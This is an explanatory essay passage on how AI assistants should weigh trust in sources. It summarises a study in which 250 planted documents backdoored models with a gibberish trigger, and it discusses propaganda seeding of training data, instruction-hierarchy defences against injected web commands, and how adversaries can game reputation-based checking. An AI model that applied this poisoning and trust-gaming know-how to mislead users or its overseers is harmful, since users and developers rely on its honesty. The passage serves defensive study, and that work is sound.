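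In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much planted text it takes to change a model's behaviour. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

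For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a model of that size would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a reaction to a phrase. They did not test whether 250 documents are enough to get information into a model, although a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, took the study to show this. Presumably almost nothing else in the training data taught the models to react differently to the phrase. Many true statements contradict a false claim about a well-known subject, and Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to plant such a claim. Souly and colleagues also found that further training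 on clean text weakened a similar planted behaviour, but they did not test whether any of it would survive the safety training that developers carry out before release.

The Pravda network has published millions of articles, but it is less clear whether they have changed any model's parameters. An assistant that cites one of the network's pages may have found it in a search. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers only to a "potential intent" to influence chatbots, though it was written by the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for seeding training data with propaganda. An American propagandist in Moscow told Russian officials that pushing their narratives could "change worldwide AI". That shows what he hoped for, but he had a motive to exaggerate, and Alyukov and colleagues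 note that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Whose instructions, and whose facts?

A web page can contain commands as well as claims, and a model that obeys them may work against its user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares such a model to an operating system that lets every program do anything. It proposes training models to follow the higher-privilege instruction when two conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels. Under its rules, for example, a tool's output must not override the platform's safety rules.

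This ranking does not determine whose factual claims to believe. Suppose a user tells an assistant that her flight leaves at nine and asks it to book a taxi. The assistant checks the airline's page, which lists the departure time as seven. The page has less authority than the user, so if it also contained an order to cancel her booking, the assistant should ignore the order. But the airline knows its timetable better than she does, so the assistant should believe the page about the time. It should tell her about the discrepancy and let her decide when to leave.

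If the assistant ranked facts the way it ranks instructions, it would believe the user and she would miss her flight. No document could correct the person who asked for it. A speaker's authority also usually stays the same across subjects, while her credibility often changes. The user may be wrong about the timetable, but she is the best source on where she wants to go.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, has a separate rule about what to believe. NPR quotes it as telling the assistant to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources", which leaves the assistant to work out which sources are reliable.

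### What too little trust costs

A machine that trusted no one would be safe from all of these tricks, but it could learn only what it observed for itself. Even a moderate excess of caution can make a machine much slower to correct its mistakes. Suppose a robot is 99 per cent sure that a bridge is open when it is really closed, and several people independently tell it so. Each is right 95 per cent of the time on such questions, which gives each report a likelihood ratio of 19. If the robot knows this, two reports raise its belief that the bridge is closed from 1 to 78 per cent. If it thinks they are right only 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and it needs twelve reports to conclude that the bridge is more likely closed than open, by which time it might have driven there several times.

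Language models can wrongly dismiss what credible sources tell them. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5 ignored most of the correct answers from credible sources. People can make the same mistake, and Alyukov and colleagues cite research suggesting that alarm about disinformation makes people more sceptical of credible reports.

Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of *blind* trust, not of trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they casually watch where everyone is going and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. This monitoring takes so little effort that they hardly notice it, and it lets them relax.

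Sperber and colleagues argue that how much vigilance is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how well it works. They see a case for relying on other people's competence, even blindly, because others are wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't. Deception is the greater problem, since a speaker's interests rarely match the hearer's exactly.

### When to check

A simple rule balances the two kinds of error. A machine should check a statement before relying on it if

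(chance that it is false) × (loss if it is false) > cost of checking

If a source has a credibility of 98 per cent and checking a statement means a loss of 1, in whatever unit the machine uses, the machine should check only when acting on a false statement would lose it more than 50. When the possible loss is 100, the expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the machine should check. When the possible loss is 10, the expected loss is only 0.2, so it should accept the statement without checking.

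Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly like this. Sperber and colleagues discuss an experiment by Daniel Gilbert, in which participants read statements about made-up word meanings, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When something distracted them from the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept what they read automatically and reject it only afterwards. But participants could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so they had little reason to make an effort. When Hasson and others (2005) used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically.

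The calculation above assumes that a check always exposes a falsehood. If it exposes only 40 per cent of them, it saves 0.8 on average when 100 is at stake, which is too little to justify the check. The calculation also has to include the losses of everyone who will rely on the answer. A check is not justified for one user who stands to lose 10, but if an assistant gives the same answer to a thousand such users, the expected loss is 200.

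Some checks are so quick that they are worthwhile even if they seldom help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. He was speaking from experience rather than reporting an experiment, but the request takes only a few seconds.

### When an adversary knows the rule

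The 98 per cent in the example is an estimate, and an adversary may have shaped it. Suppose a machine estimates reliability with the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), and a new source makes 99 true statements in a row. Its credibility is then 100/101, or just over 99 per cent. If the machine would lose 100 by believing a false statement, its expected loss from believing the next one unchecked is 0.99, slightly less than the loss from checking it. The source can therefore tell one lie unchecked after 99 true statements that may all have been trivial.

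Separate records for each subject help only if the adversary built his reputation on a different subject from the one he lies about. A longer record doesn't help either, because an honest source and a patient liar have identical records until the lie. If one source in fifty is waiting for an occasion like this one, the chance that the statement is false stays at 2 per cent or more, however many true statements about minor matters came before it. More statements from the same source cannot remove this risk, just as they cannot remove the doubts of Yudkowsky's AI about its programmers. When much is at stake, the machine should estimate how often sources lie when they stand to gain, and give little weight to how accurate this one has been when it had nothing to gain.

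An adversary can also make checking harder. A swindler can say that an offer ends in an hour, which leaves the buyer little time to check it. Alyukov and colleagues mention a campaign called Operation Overload, which flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories, using up the time they needed for checking.

A deceiver can also plant a false claim in the places where the machine will check it. If the machine reads a story on one of the Pravda network's sites and then finds it on twenty of the network's other sites, it has spent effort on a check that could not have exposed a lie. When Diller's android wants to confirm that a visitor works for the water company, it should call the number on an old bill, not the one on the visitor's card.
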